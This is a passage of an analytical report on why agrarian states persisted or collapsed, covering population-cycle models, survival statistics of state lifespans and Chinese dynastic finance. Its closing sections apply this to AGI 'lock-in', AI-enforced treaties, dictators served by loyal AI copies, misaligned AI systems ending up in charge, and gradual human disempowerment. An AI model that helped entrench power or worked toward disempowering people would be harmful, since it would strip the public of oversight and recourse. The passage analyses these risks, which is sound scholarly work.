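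The dating is also loose. The theory predicts cycles of two to three centuries, but the Sui cycle lasts 80 years and the Plantagenet cycle in England lasts 334. The Chinese table omits the years from 770 to 907, when the Tang still reigned over a much weaker state. If cycles can vary this much in length, and researchers choose the turning points after looking at the record, few histories could contradict the theory.

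Turchin and Korotayev ran a more demanding test, asking whether a large population tends to come before rising unrest and whether unrest tends to come before slower population growth. In Han China, population explained 72% of the variation in how fast unrest was rising or falling. Comparing population and unrest at the same date explained only 9%, because unrest peaks after population does. For England between 1450 and 1800, their models of population and unrest explained 85–93% of the variation. When they fitted their models to half of each record and predicted the other half, the correlation between prediction and record was above 0.8 in most cases.

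These results support a delayed feedback between population and disorder, but they rest on very few cycles. The Han data contain two, one in each half of the record. Turchin and Korotayev also smoothed the lists of revolts into continuous curves, and a smooth curve is easy to predict from its own recent past. Most importantly for the question of stasis, their Chinese data stop in AD 1000, before technical change in China slowed. For the Yuan, Ming and Qing, the evidence is the rougher comparison in the table.

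### What the model leaves out

The equations do not include weather. Cold or drought would lower the ceiling, and this would hurt a dynasty's finances more if the country was already crowded. With the values above, if a drought cut the ceiling by 10%, a dynasty ruling 25 million people would still collect more than twice what it spent. If it ruled 50 million, its taxes would fall from two-thirds of its spending to less than a third. This may be what happened at the end of the Ming, whose finances were already failing when an exceptionally severe drought struck northern China in the late 1630s.

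Lawson and Oak (2013), in *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states*, doubt that climate can be a general explanation, since Sasanian Persia thrived while farming declined in the neighbouring Roman Empire. They propose an internal cause instead. In their model, several factions pool their resources, and each draws out a share that depends on its political influence. Influence brings wealth and wealth brings more influence, so the leading faction pulls further ahead during peace. A weak faction eventually does better by rebelling, despite the losses rebellion brings. Its departure leaves less for those who stay, which may push the next weakest faction to rebel. The model therefore implies that a state is in most danger when its leading faction is strongest.

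In Lawson and Oak's model, a society with fixed techniques and a constant population can still break down periodically, because peace concentrates power. They did not test the model statistically.

Invasion is the other important omission. Turchin and Korotayev leave foreign wars out of their model and chose to study societies with few serious rivals. Bennett (2016), in *The Spread of Agrarian States*, notes that most versions of the theory describe a single isolated state with a fixed ceiling. Yet the disaster in the table's Northern Song row was an invasion by the Jurchen, a people from the north-east who captured the Song capital in 1127. The Mongols conquered the rest of Song China by 1279. They had become dangerous after Genghis Khan united the steppe tribes, another shift in power without new weapons.

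Internal crisis and invasion could also combine to bring down a dynasty. In 1644, after Li Zicheng's rebels took Beijing, a Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to fight the rebels. A government with money and loyal troops would have had a better chance of keeping both out.

The model also does not account well for how long disorder lasted. Korotayev (2005), in *Comment on: Dynamical Feedbacks between Population Growth and Sociopolitical Instability*, notes that long periods of internal war always separated collapse from recovery. He credits Turchin with explaining these periods, whereas in Nefedov's earlier model recovery began at once. But in the cycle worked out above, the war lasts only 25 years, while rival states fought over China for most of the period between 220 and 589.

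Models of this kind do not always predict collapse. *Generalized models as a universal approach to the analysis of nonlinear dynamical systems* discusses one with farmers, bandits and rulers, which can produce either repeated dynastic cycles or a dynasty that stays in power. Turchin's equations also settle into a steady state for some parameter values. The outcome these models predict for China depends on quantities such as *a* and *α* that nobody has measured.

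### Longer reigns over a weaker state

Governments can also run short of money because of the way rulers protect themselves. In *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* (2022), the Harvard political scientist Yuhua Wang found that emperors of weak states often reigned longer than emperors of strong ones. He attributes this to what he calls the sovereign's dilemma. If the leading families have close ties to one another, they can cooperate to strengthen the state, but also to remove the emperor. If they are divided, the emperor is safer, but nobody can organise the taxes and reforms that a strong state needs.

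The Tang had the first kind of elite, a few aristocratic families who dominated the court and married into one another. *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power*, an article from Harvard's Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies, says that the elite deposed five of the twelve late Tang emperors. The dynasty was nevertheless one of China's strongest. Huang Chao's rebels killed many of the aristocrats in the 880s, and the Song filled its offices through the examinations instead. Successful candidates usually had land and relatives in their home provinces, and many preferred to protect these from the tax collector.

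Wang measured the strength of the state by sorting the major fiscal policies listed in a 1981 history of Chinese public finance into those that raised taxes and those that lowered them. He found that emperors stayed in power longer as the state grew weaker. A count of policies is an indirect measure, because a single reform may raise more revenue than several smaller ones, and a government may also cut taxes because it has plenty of money.

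Dividing the years of each dynasty by its number of rulers gives a rough average reign of 14 years for the Tang, 19 for the Northern Song, 17 for both the Southern Song and the Ming, and 27 for the Qing. The Yuan average of 9 years does not fit the upward trend. Most of the final rise comes from two Qing emperors who each reigned for about sixty years, since the other eight averaged 18. Stronger evidence that emperors became more secure is that no Qing emperor formally lost the throne before 1912, although the empress dowager Cixi confined one of them to the palace from 1898.

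The Qing also show how a secure ruler could leave the state weaker. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor, who reigned for sixty years, promised never to raise the total head tax. The government therefore could not collect more head tax even though China's population roughly tripled by 1850. In Turchin's model, revenue falls because crowded farmers have nothing to spare, but here a secure ruler gave up part of it. To defeat the Taiping, the court had to let provincial officials raise their own armies and taxes. In 1911 one province after another declared independence, and the dynasty abdicated a few months later. Wang thinks imperial China ultimately fell because its emperors kept the elite divided.

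Ruler security and the strength of the state therefore moved in opposite directions. The pattern was similar in Byzantium, where emperors were insecure but the tax system was effective, and in Tokugawa Japan, where the shoguns were secure but the government was short of money. Slow technical change does not explain the pattern in China, because emperors were already becoming safer under the Song, when Chinese invention was at its fastest.

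### Japan's level population

Japan is the main counterexample to the idea that technological stagnation must end in a population crisis. Its population barely grew between 1721 and 1846, while China's grew by hundreds of millions in the years before the Taiping rebellion.

Japan's population was more stable than China's partly because of family decisions. Japanese villagers usually passed the farm to a single heir, and many limited the size of their families through abortion and infanticide. Famine and disease in the big cities also held the population down.

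In Turchin's equations, if the population stopped growing at 40 million, under a ceiling of 60 million, taxes would exceed spending by a third every year, and the reserves would never run out. As far as this mechanism goes, a society with unchanging techniques could stay at peace indefinitely. In the model, unchanging techniques cause collapse only when the population keeps growing until the land can no longer support both the people and their government.

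Japan fits this only in part. Its population was stable, but its lords were in debt. In the model, an empty treasury leads to civil war almost immediately. The Tokugawa peace continued after the money ran out because it rested on the shoguns' controls over lords and villages, which the model leaves out.

Japan's rulers did not plan for the population to stay level either. From the late eighteenth century, several domains campaigned against infanticide and paid poor villagers to raise more children, because they wanted more taxpayers.

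## Do slower-changing states live longer in large samples?

We cannot tell how much of a state's long life is luck by studying only long-lived states such as Japan, Egypt, Byzantium and China. Several researchers have compiled large samples that include short-lived states and applied survival analysis, which actuaries use to study human deaths.

The central quantity is the hazard rate, a state's chance of ending in the next year. If it is 0.5% at every age, a young state and an old one are equally likely to fall next year, and the average state lasts 200 years. The share still standing after *t* years is then

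e^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the average lifespan. About 37% of states outlive the average. If the hazard rises with age, as it does for people, hardly any state lasts several times as long as the average. If it falls with age, a few last extremely long.

### Does the risk rise with age?

In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman found a constant hazard among 42 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600, meaning that an empire's risk of ending did not change with its age. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, compared with about 220 in Arbesman's sample. A constant hazard with that average implies a median lifespan of 207 years, and the actual median was 210. Ciliberti notes that a good fit does not prove the hazard was constant.

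Arbesman relied on lists of empires that the political scientist Rein Taagepera published in the late 1970s. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* warns that the English sources readily available then were very Eurocentric. It also casts doubt on some entries, such as the one for a Median empire that reached the Indus in 600 BC.

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer, Egbert van Nes and colleagues studied 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. A state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed roughly constant. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that they found the same pattern among 291 societies in Seshat, a database of world history that archaeologists and historians maintain. Their results agree with Arbesman's and Ciliberti's for old states but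 not for young ones.

States may become more fragile in their first two centuries. *Why civilizations collapse* (2024) lists possible reasons, including exhausted soil, growing inequality and the rising cost of a complicated government. Scheffer and his colleagues inferred these reasons from the timescale and left the causes of long life for later work. One of them, Tim Lenton, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that some societies lived much longer but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". If he is right, these societies did not survive by standing still, but the study did not measure reinvention.

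Gaps in the record could also produce the early rise. A kingdom that fell after fifteen years may have left no chronicle or inscription, so the samples probably miss many of the shortest-lived states. This would make young states look safer than they were, so the hazard would seem to rise even if it were constant.

Chinese dynasties are much better dated, but researchers disagree about them too. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) reports that an analysis of 22 dynasties found their lifespans follow a power law. Under a simple power law, the hazard falls with age, so a dynasty that has lasted 200 years is half as likely to end in the next year as one that has lasted 100.

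*Bilinear Effect in Complex Systems* (Lam, Bellavia and colleagues, 2010) ranks 31 Chinese dynasties by lifespan and finds that the lifespans fall along two straight lines. Up to an age of about 57 years, one dynasty ended for every 3.6 years of age. After that, one ended for every 22 years. The paper concludes that surviving makes a dynasty stronger, but its figures support this only in part. About a dozen dynasties lasted well beyond 57 years, and losing one of twelve every 22 years is a risk of about 0.4% a year for each. Once only three remained, losing one every 22 years was a risk of 1.5% a year. The risk therefore dropped sharply at 57 years and then climbed again, which fits the fact that Chinese dynasties rarely lasted much more than 300 years. The paper also finds the two-line pattern in airline ratings and in online votes for Chinese comic actors, so the pattern may have little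 to do with government.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, studied how the territory of fourteen empires grew and shrank. Their equation is

d*x*/d*t* = *r*·*x*·(1 − e^(*αt*)).

Here *x* is territory as a share of its peak, *r* is the rate of early expansion, and *t* is the number of years since the peak (negative before it). The last term stands for the burden of administration, which grows at the rate *α* and turns growth into decline. In the best fit for the British Empire, the burden grows by about 7% a year. Britain had roughly 1,000 colonial officials in 1900 and nearly 18,000 colonial posts in 1954, an increase of between 5% and 6% a year.

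If such a burden grew in every state, stopping invention would not save any of them. But Roman and colleagues excluded Byzantium, Rome, the Ottoman Empire and Ming China because their histories contain reforms, recoveries or long plateaus that the equation cannot describe. They also smoothed out some sudden losses, such as the Mongol Empire's recorded fall from 24 to 11 million square kilometres in one year. Their law describes empires that rose and fell once, which leaves out several of the longest-lived ones.

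### What counts as the end of a state

All these results depend on when researchers decide that a state has ended. The 2023 study took its 324 states from MOROS, a dataset compiled by Luke Kemp and Oscar Rousham. The full dataset gives start and end dates for more than 440 states between 3100 BC and 2021.

Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that extract resources by force from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. To qualify, a state also had to rule more than one city and work without depending on a ruler's personal charisma. It ended when its form, function or sovereignty changed significantly. He took the dates from common expert opinion and, where experts disagreed, recorded the earliest and latest credible ones.

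Under this definition, a state can end through events as different as Rome's change from republic to empire and a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. Kemp marked the Chinese cases in which warlords or coups changed the dynasty, but he has not yet recorded why states ended or whether their institutions collapsed. The average of about 200 years therefore mixes the survival of states with something closer to the security of rulers, and it cannot show how many states fell to a new technique.

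Researchers also apply such rules unevenly. The data Ciliberti used split China at every change of dynasty but do not split Byzantium, where one family rarely kept the throne for more than a century. If Byzantium were split the same way, it would count as a series of short-lived states.

MOROS excludes city-states and thirty named polities, either because they may not have been states or because their dates are too uncertain. The excluded polities include Venice, the Papal States, Benin, the Maya and Elam, an ancient kingdom in what is now Iran. Venice and Elam are two of the five longest-lived polities in Ciliberti's data, so leaving them out makes very long lives look rarer.

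Seshat has a different problem, because it divides history into periods as well as states. Its *Egypt* page splits the Old Kingdom into a "classic" and a "late" part around 2350 BC and labels the link between them "continuity". A survival study that uses such entries unchanged can record the end of a state where historians have only marked a new period. Kemp used Seshat as one of his sources, so agreement between the two databases is not independent confirmation.

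### How many states would last a thousand years by luck?

If states last 200 years on average and their risk of ending stays constant, a state's chance of lasting 1,000 years is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. Among 440 states, about three would last that long without any special protection. The longest-lived of the 440 would last about 1,330 years on average.

The table applies the same calculation to the cases from earlier sections. The last column uses Ciliberti's average of 298 years.

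| Case | Years | Chance if the average is 200 | Expected number among 440 | Chance if the average is 298 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa Japan | 265 | 27% | 117 | 41% |
| Egypt's New Kingdom | 480 | 9% | 40 | 20% |
| Byzantium to 1204 | 809 | 1.8% | 8 | 7% |
| Egypt's first united period | 920 | 1.0% | 4 | 5% |
| Byzantium to 1453 | 1,058 | 0.5% | 2 | 3% |
| Pharaonic Egypt as one state | 3,000 | 0.00003% | 0.0001 | 0.004% |

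The length of Tokugawa rule is unremarkable, since more than a quarter of states would last that long by chance. Byzantium was exceptional, but in a sample this large a few states should be. Walls, taxes and a shared idea of the state all helped Byzantium survive, but a thousand-year state can appear in a sample even if no state in it was better protected than the rest.

Only Egypt, if counted as a single state of 3,000 years, doesn't fit. About one in 7,000 samples of 440 states would contain one that lasted so long. But pharaonic Egypt broke up several times. Manetho's thirty dynasties over roughly 2,770 years average about 92 years each, or somewhat longer because some overlapped. Counted by dynasty, Egypt's governments were shorter-lived than the average state. The earliest entry in Kemp's dataset, MOROS, is "Egyptian Dynasties I and II", so it divides Egypt too.

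Ciliberti's data allow a rough check of the calculation. If the hazard were constant, about six of his 168 empires would be expected to last 1,000 years, and his five longest all did. The two longest, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, lasted around 2,000 years each, but the expected number of empires that old is only 0.2. Either these two were unusually durable or their dates combine governments that should be counted separately.

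A good match with chance does not rule out real differences between states. Suppose half of all states had an average life of 100 years and the other half 300, perhaps because the second group had better natural defences. The overall average would still be 200 years, but about eight of 440 states would reach 1,000 years, nearly all of them from the second group, compared with three if every state had the same 200-year average. The overall risk of collapse would also seem to fall with age, because the fragile states had gone. To tell luck from protection, a researcher would need to know what the survivors had in common and whether the states that fell lacked it.

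### Lifespans and the pace of invention

None of these studies relates a state's lifespan to how fast its technology changed. *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* comes close but treats technology as fixed, grouping civilisations from 3000 BC to AD 1000 together because they were all agrarian and so had similar sources of energy.

Techniques changed slowly by modern standards in nearly every state in these samples, yet the average state ended after two or three centuries. This is a problem for the claim that slow change is enough to make a state last. The samples cannot show whether faster change would have ended these states sooner. Modern states are the obvious comparison, but most of them still exist, so their full lifespans are unknown.

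Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* reports work with Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg on the reigns of every Chinese emperor between 221 BC and 1911. Reigns ended at a constant rate, and half were over within ten years. This pattern held through both the inventive Song period and the slower centuries that followed, which is evidence against a large effect of technical change on how long emperors reigned. The constant rate seems to conflict with Wang's finding that emperors became safer, but a single curve can fit the whole record reasonably well even if their security gradually improved. Reigns also end when emperors die of old age, so their length is only a rough measure of security.

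Seshat has the most promising data for a direct test. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) describes records of more than 200 variables for over 370 polities at 100-year intervals. Researchers have used these records to find out what predicts changes in military technology. Testing whether such changes predict the end of a state would require the same records.

A simulation comes closest to connecting technology with how long states last. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) models farming states and steppe nomads across Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Each state has farmers and a small class of warriors. It takes a neighbouring region when it can send 20% more warriors there than the occupier can, and supplying them becomes harder with distance. When the number of warriors in a region reaches 85% of what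 its land can support, the state splits and civil war begins.

Bennett's simulation of states includes technical advances at particular places and dates, such as horse cavalry on the steppe around 1000 BC and better farming after AD 1000. Cavalry pushed nearby states to organise larger armies, and those states grew much bigger. But states still broke up mainly because their warrior class kept growing after their territory had stopped expanding. The simulation matches much of the historical record of how many states existed, where they were and how long they lasted.

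By his figures, land under a state supports three times as many people as land outside one. If warriors start at a third of the new limit and grow at his basic rate of 1.35% a year, a state that never expands would reach the trigger for civil war in about 180 years, close to the two centuries in the 2023 study. If a farming improvement then doubled what the land could support, it would postpone the war by about 150 years.

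In Bennett's model, as in Turchin's, better farming delays collapse. New military methods help one state expand but may destroy its neighbour. The simulation is limited evidence about causes, however, since Bennett built the 85% rule into it. It shows that population pressure could produce much of the historical pattern. But a new weapon cannot set off a coup in the model, so the simulation cannot rule out that technical change had a large effect on real states.

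### A model of thousand-year empires

Cheon and Poghosyan, in *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires*, name ancient Egypt and Byzantium as examples of the "millennium empire". Their model starts from *asabiya*, a word that the fourteenth-century North African historian Ibn Khaldun used for the solidarity that lets a group conquer and rule. They add a second resource, "metaasabiya", which covers religion, science, art and other cultural assets. The equations are

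d*A*/d*t* = [*c*/(1 + *f*)]·(*S* + *fR*)·*A*·(1 − *A*/*h*) − *a*

d*S*/d*t* = *r*·(1 − *A*/2*b*)·*S*·(1 − *S*)

d*R*/d*t* = *q*·(1 − *A*/2*d*)·*S*·*R*·(1 − *R*)

*A* is the size of the polity and *h* is the largest size its land allows. *S* is solidarity and *R* is culture, both between 0 and 1, and *f* is the weight of culture relative to solidarity. *a* is a constant drain that the polity must overcome, and *c*, *r* and *q* set the speed of change. Solidarity fades once the polity grows beyond 2*b*, and culture fades only beyond a larger size, 2*d*.

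In the main example, the largest possible size is 1. Solidarity fades when a polity's size is above 0.4, and culture fades when it is above 0.8. A polity that starts at a size of 0.245 rises once and falls, while one that starts at 0.405 settles and lasts indefinitely. Polities that start between these sizes can rise a second time because of their culture, and then either fall or last.

Once solidarity has faded to zero, culture holds the lasting empire together. Culture can then no longer change, because the third equation multiplies its rate of change by solidarity, *S*. With Cheon and Poghosyan's parameter values, the empire lasts only if culture has reached at least 0.24 by the time solidarity is gone. They count technological advances as part of culture, so past invention helps an empire to last. But the empire is permanent only because they assume that culture cannot decay without solidarity.

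The model shows that a polity could outlast its founding solidarity if its institutions preserved enough of what that solidarity had built. This resembles Kaldellis's account of Byzantium, where the imperial office and the tax system survived individual emperors. But Cheon and Poghosyan chose the model's numbers to illustrate possible outcomes and did not estimate solidarity or culture for any Egyptian or Byzantine date. The model also leaves out invaders, droughts and disputed successions, so nothing in it can end an empire that has stabilized.

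### A test that could settle it

A direct test would estimate how technical change affects the hazard rate. A standard equation for this is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*)·e^(*βx*),

where *h*₀(*t*) is the ordinary risk for a state of age *t*, and *x* measures how much techniques changed over the previous century. If *β* is zero, technical change makes no difference. If it is 0.4, one extra unit of change makes a state about 1.5 times as likely to end in a given year.

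The measure *x* would have to cover weapons, farming and communication separately, since better farming may delay collapse while a new weapon may hasten it. It would also have to distinguish a state's own techniques from its neighbours', since a static state may have inventive rivals.

Researchers would also need to record how each state ended. A palace coup, a conquest and a break-up into provinces involve different kinds of stability, and MOROS does not yet separate them. The equation should include size, natural barriers and the strength of rivals, because an isolated state may be both static and safe. Stability can also cause stasis, so researchers would have to measure technical change before any crisis began. Records taken once a century are too coarse for this, because a state that lasted 200 years has only two or three entries. Those cannot show whether a new weapon arrived before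 a civil war or because of it. The most useful cases would be techniques that came from outside on a known date, as guns did in Japan.

The sample might still be too small. If researchers compared equal numbers of fast-changing and slow-changing states, they would need about 190 endings to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third cut in yearly risk at the usual standard of evidence. To detect a cut of one-fifth, they would need about 630, more than MOROS contains. In practice they would need even more, because neighbouring states often fall together, as many did around 1177 BC at the end of the Bronze Age.

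## What do these cases suggest for humans and AI after progress ends?

The large samples do not show whether faster invention shortens the lives of states, but historians know a good deal about how particular states ended. We can use those endings to test the idea that political arrangements will stop changing once there is nothing left to invent. If so, any lasting division of power, rights and resources between people and AI systems (a human–AI arrangement) would stop changing too.

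### How an arrangement could last for millions of years

The fullest statement of the argument is Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in*. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They define lock-in as an event, such as human extinction, after which some feature of the long-run future is much less uncertain. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues chosen values for millions of years, but they do not claim that anyone will build one.

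A written constitution is a poor record of values, because its drafters cannot foresee every dispute. An AI system that had learned the views of an institution's founders in detail could rule on new cases, and the institution could store identical copies of it in many places. Majority voting among the copies would also reduce errors. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of giving a corrupted answer, a majority of three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. Voting would not catch a flaw that all the copies shared. The institution could also restart an unaltered copy of the original whenever a serious question came up. If the institution had far more military and economic power than anyone else, it could watch possible rivals closely enough to stop them from catching up.

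Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman then explain why each of their four past causes of instability could disappear. A world government would have no foreigners to invade it. Medicine might end ageing, and AI systems do not age. New technologies might stop changing values even before technological maturity, because an invention is unlikely to let a weak group overtake a coalition that already dominates the world. Rebels would have little chance against an army and police force of loyal AI systems.

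In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always settles. He expects upheavals from invention to end, and better forecasting to let governments manage droughts, floods and disease. Outside interference could also end, either because one power ruled the world or because of lasting defence-dominance, in which holding territory takes so many fewer resources than seizing it that even weak powers keep what they have. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. If defenders still had the advantage when technology stopped advancing, attackers could not invent a way to overcome it.

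### What ended the historical states

The table is an inference from the separate histories of ten states. It sorts their endings by the four causes in *AGI and Lock-in*.

| Ending | Causes | Part played by new techniques | If progress had ended everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt's Old Kingdom, about 2180 BC | Internal, perhaps with low floods | None | Could still have happened |
| Egypt's Middle Kingdom, by about 1650 BC | Internal, then foreign | Chariots may have helped the Hyksos keep the north | Could still have happened |
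| Eastern Han China, 220 | Internal | None | Could still have happened |
| Western Roman Empire, 476 | Foreign and internal | None | Could still have happened |
| Sasanian Persia, 651 | Foreign | None | Could still have happened |
| Byzantium, 1204 | Internal, then foreign | None | Could still have happened |
| Ming China, 1644 | Internal, then foreign, with drought | Little | Could still have happened |
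| Byzantium, 1453 | Foreign | Cannon probably decided the date | Probably some years later |
| Tokugawa Japan, 1868 | Technological, foreign and internal | Steam warships and rifles were central | Probably not in this way |
| Qing China, 1912 | Internal and foreign | British arms exposed and deepened its weakness | Perhaps, through internal revolt |

New techniques were central to the end of one of the ten states and contributed to the end of perhaps three others. Rebels, rival generals or breakaway provinces helped end eight, and foreign powers helped end eight. More than half of Byzantine reigns ended with the ruler's natural death, but natural death did not by itself end any of the ten states. Failed harvests, which are not among the four causes, probably contributed to two of the endings.

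These ten states are not a random sample, and other choices would give a higher technological share. The Aztec empire, which *AGI and Lock-in* mentions, lasted about a century before Spanish invaders destroyed it with the help of steel, horses and local allies. But the table fits Turchin's and Bennett's models, which suggest that states can fail regularly without new technology.

Progress would also have to end in every country at once, as Japan shows. For two centuries after the shogunate expelled the Portuguese, no European ship could force it to readmit them. If European technology had stopped advancing after the expulsion, Perry could not have arrived with steam warships, and Satsuma could not have bought modern rifles.

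A short calculation shows how much the claim about invention can deliver. Suppose that states last 200 years on average and that new techniques cause a share *s* of all endings, independently of the other causes. Removing them would raise the average life to

200/(1 − *s*) years.

If new techniques caused a quarter of state endings, stopping invention would raise the average lifespan from 200 years to 267. If they caused half, it would rise to 400, and if they caused nine-tenths, to 2,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, a state's yearly risk of ending would have to fall from one in 200 to about one in 1.4 million. The end of invention therefore cannot make a state last that long unless something also removes nearly all the rebellions, invasions and crises. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this, since they combine technological maturity with unageing rulers and loyal AI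 systems. The calculation counts against the simpler view that maturity alone would be enough.

MacAskill describes how the risk could fall so far. A government that could hold power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 95% chance of surviving each of these lengthening periods, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 42% chance of lasting more than a million. With a constant 5% risk of losing power each decade, it would almost certainly be gone within a thousand years.

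Past states do not seem to have achieved the continually falling risk that MacAskill's scenario requires. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose during its first two centuries and then stayed level. The Tokugawa shoguns came close, since each inherited a system that made his successor safer, but the system failed within fifteen years of meeting an outside threat.

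### Japan's guns as an example

*AGI and Lock-in* uses Japan as an example of foreign intervention. Following Jared Diamond, it reports that isolated Japan almost completely suppressed guns and that the government took them up again after the American fleet came in 1853. But villagers and samurai had kept their guns, and orders for new ones had been recovering since the 1740s. After 1853 the Japanese changed the type of gun they bought.

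The collapse of the Tokugawa shogunate is as much a case of technological change as of foreign intervention. Perry's arrival started the collapse, but foreign ships had become dangerous because Western technology had advanced while Japan's had not.

The correction to Perrin's account matters more for whether a government can ban a technology. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a dominant institution would have to keep others from getting weapons of mass destruction, and might have to suppress forms of AI better than its own. Japan would have been an encouraging precedent if it had given up guns, as Perrin claimed. The shogunate never got rid of them, but it kept track of bulk orders until Satsuma could buy from foreign merchants at Nagasaki. A world government would have no foreign merchants to contend with, so monitoring might work better for it than it did for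 the shoguns. This comparison is this report's inference and does not appear in *AGI and Lock-in*.

### A low ceiling and the real one

Historical states with static technology were far below the limits of what is possible. Egyptian officials could measure a poor flood but could not make the river rise. A technologically mature society could store far more food, desalinate seawater and predict most natural disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that even an asteroid strike or a giant volcanic eruption would not end an AI civilisation, because it could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. A mature society therefore looks much safer from natural disasters than any state in the historical record.

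The military balance is harder to predict. Technological maturity would not stop powers from uniting, as the Arabs and the Mongols did without new weapons. Among ten equally strong powers, nine could combine against one, so each would be safe from any coalition only if it could hold off nine times its own strength. Nobody knows whether mature weapons will favour the defender that much. If they favour the attacker instead, no later invention will shift the advantage back.

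Treaties enforced by AI might help. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, and could inspect each other's systems to confirm it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this could solve commitment problems, because a rising power could make a promise that its own army would enforce. The lords' families kept in Edo served a similar purpose until the shogunate sent them home in 1862. An AI-enforced treaty would be more durable only if its makers gave nobody the power to relax it, and they might regret that once circumstances changed.

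### Rulers who do not die

The Byzantine figures give a rough estimate of how much longer rulers would stay in power if they did not age. Dumbarton Oaks lists 88 rulers over 1,058 years, or one every 12 years, and domestic enemies or foreign war removed 40 of them. If none had died naturally or retired, and the yearly risk of violent removal had stayed the same, the average reign would have been about 26 years instead of 12. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a similar analysis by Anders Sandberg, in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. It also cites Bryan Caplan, who argues that the succession of leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Ageing may therefore affect a regime's ideology more than its survival.

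The loyalty of a ruler's supporters probably matters more, as many Byzantine emperors and the last shogun found. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) points out that a regime cannot be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but could much more easily secure the permanent loyalty of AI ones. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. No historical ruler had such supporters, and they would remove the cause of most coups.

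Success would depend on solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems act on the goals their makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that nobody has solved it yet but suspect that enough time and effort would. They expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge if people keep building more capable systems without solving it. Such a world might also become stable, though not in a form that people had chosen.

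### Crowding at the ceiling

In Turchin's model, states broke down as the population grew towards a fixed ceiling. Technological maturity would fix the ceiling permanently. AI systems could also reach it much faster than farmers did, because software is quick to copy. An uncrowded population in the model doubles in 46 years. If the number of AI systems doubled every month, it would grow from 1% of what the available energy and chips could support to 100% in less than seven months.

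Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks a society of digital people, meaning people who exist as software, might be more stable. If they quickly filled the available space and did not die, no new generation would replace the old one, and he regards the replacement of generations as a large source of change.

This may be difficult, because in Turchin's equations a government that lives on taxes runs a deficit once the population nears the ceiling. A mature society might need a rule that limits the copying of AI systems, much as Japanese families limited births. Someone would have to enforce it, because anyone who broke it would gain workers and perhaps voters. Turchin wrote his equations for farming societies, so extending them to AI systems is speculative. His cycles also depend on a response to crowding that comes decades late, whereas a government could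 respond within days.

### When rulers no longer need people

Every ruler in these cases needed large numbers of people to grow food, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need has kept states roughly in line with what people want, and that AI could end it. States invested in schools partly because they needed skilled workers, and extended political rights partly because they needed willing soldiers. Police and soldiers could refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising, so every government had to avoid antagonising them too much.

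If AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and staffed the police, these reasons for treating people well would weaken, even if no AI system ever tried to take power. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should start taxing AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The paper goes too far in saying that most people in Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia is a high-income country that spends heavily on its citizens. Rentier states are better evidence that people can lose political influence while living fairly well.

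The historical cases support Kulveit and colleagues on the importance of labour. Japanese lords seldom shot at protesting farmers, whose harvests paid for everything the lords did. In Mayshar and colleagues' model of Egyptian taxation, even a ruler with perfect information leaves a farming family enough to live on, because he needs somebody to farm. If machines farmed the land, nothing in the model would stop him from taking everything. Mayshar and colleagues did not write about AI, and their model leaves out law, conscience and rebellion.

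*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. People own the companies, land and machines, so income from AI would go to them by default, and governments could tax and redistribute it. With truthful AI advisers, the few dozen people who control the leading governments and AI companies would know that they were about to lose control and could agree to prevent it. The reply therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small human elite. It guesses that this, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, is about ten times more likely than well-aligned systems disempowering everyone. It adds that handing decisions to AI systems could be good if they were competent and acted in people's interests.

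Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument about taxes. If people live on payments from the state, their welfare depends on a government that no longer depends on them, so redistribution moves the problem from the economy to politics. The disagreement is over whether people can keep their property and legal rights when they have nothing else to bargain with.

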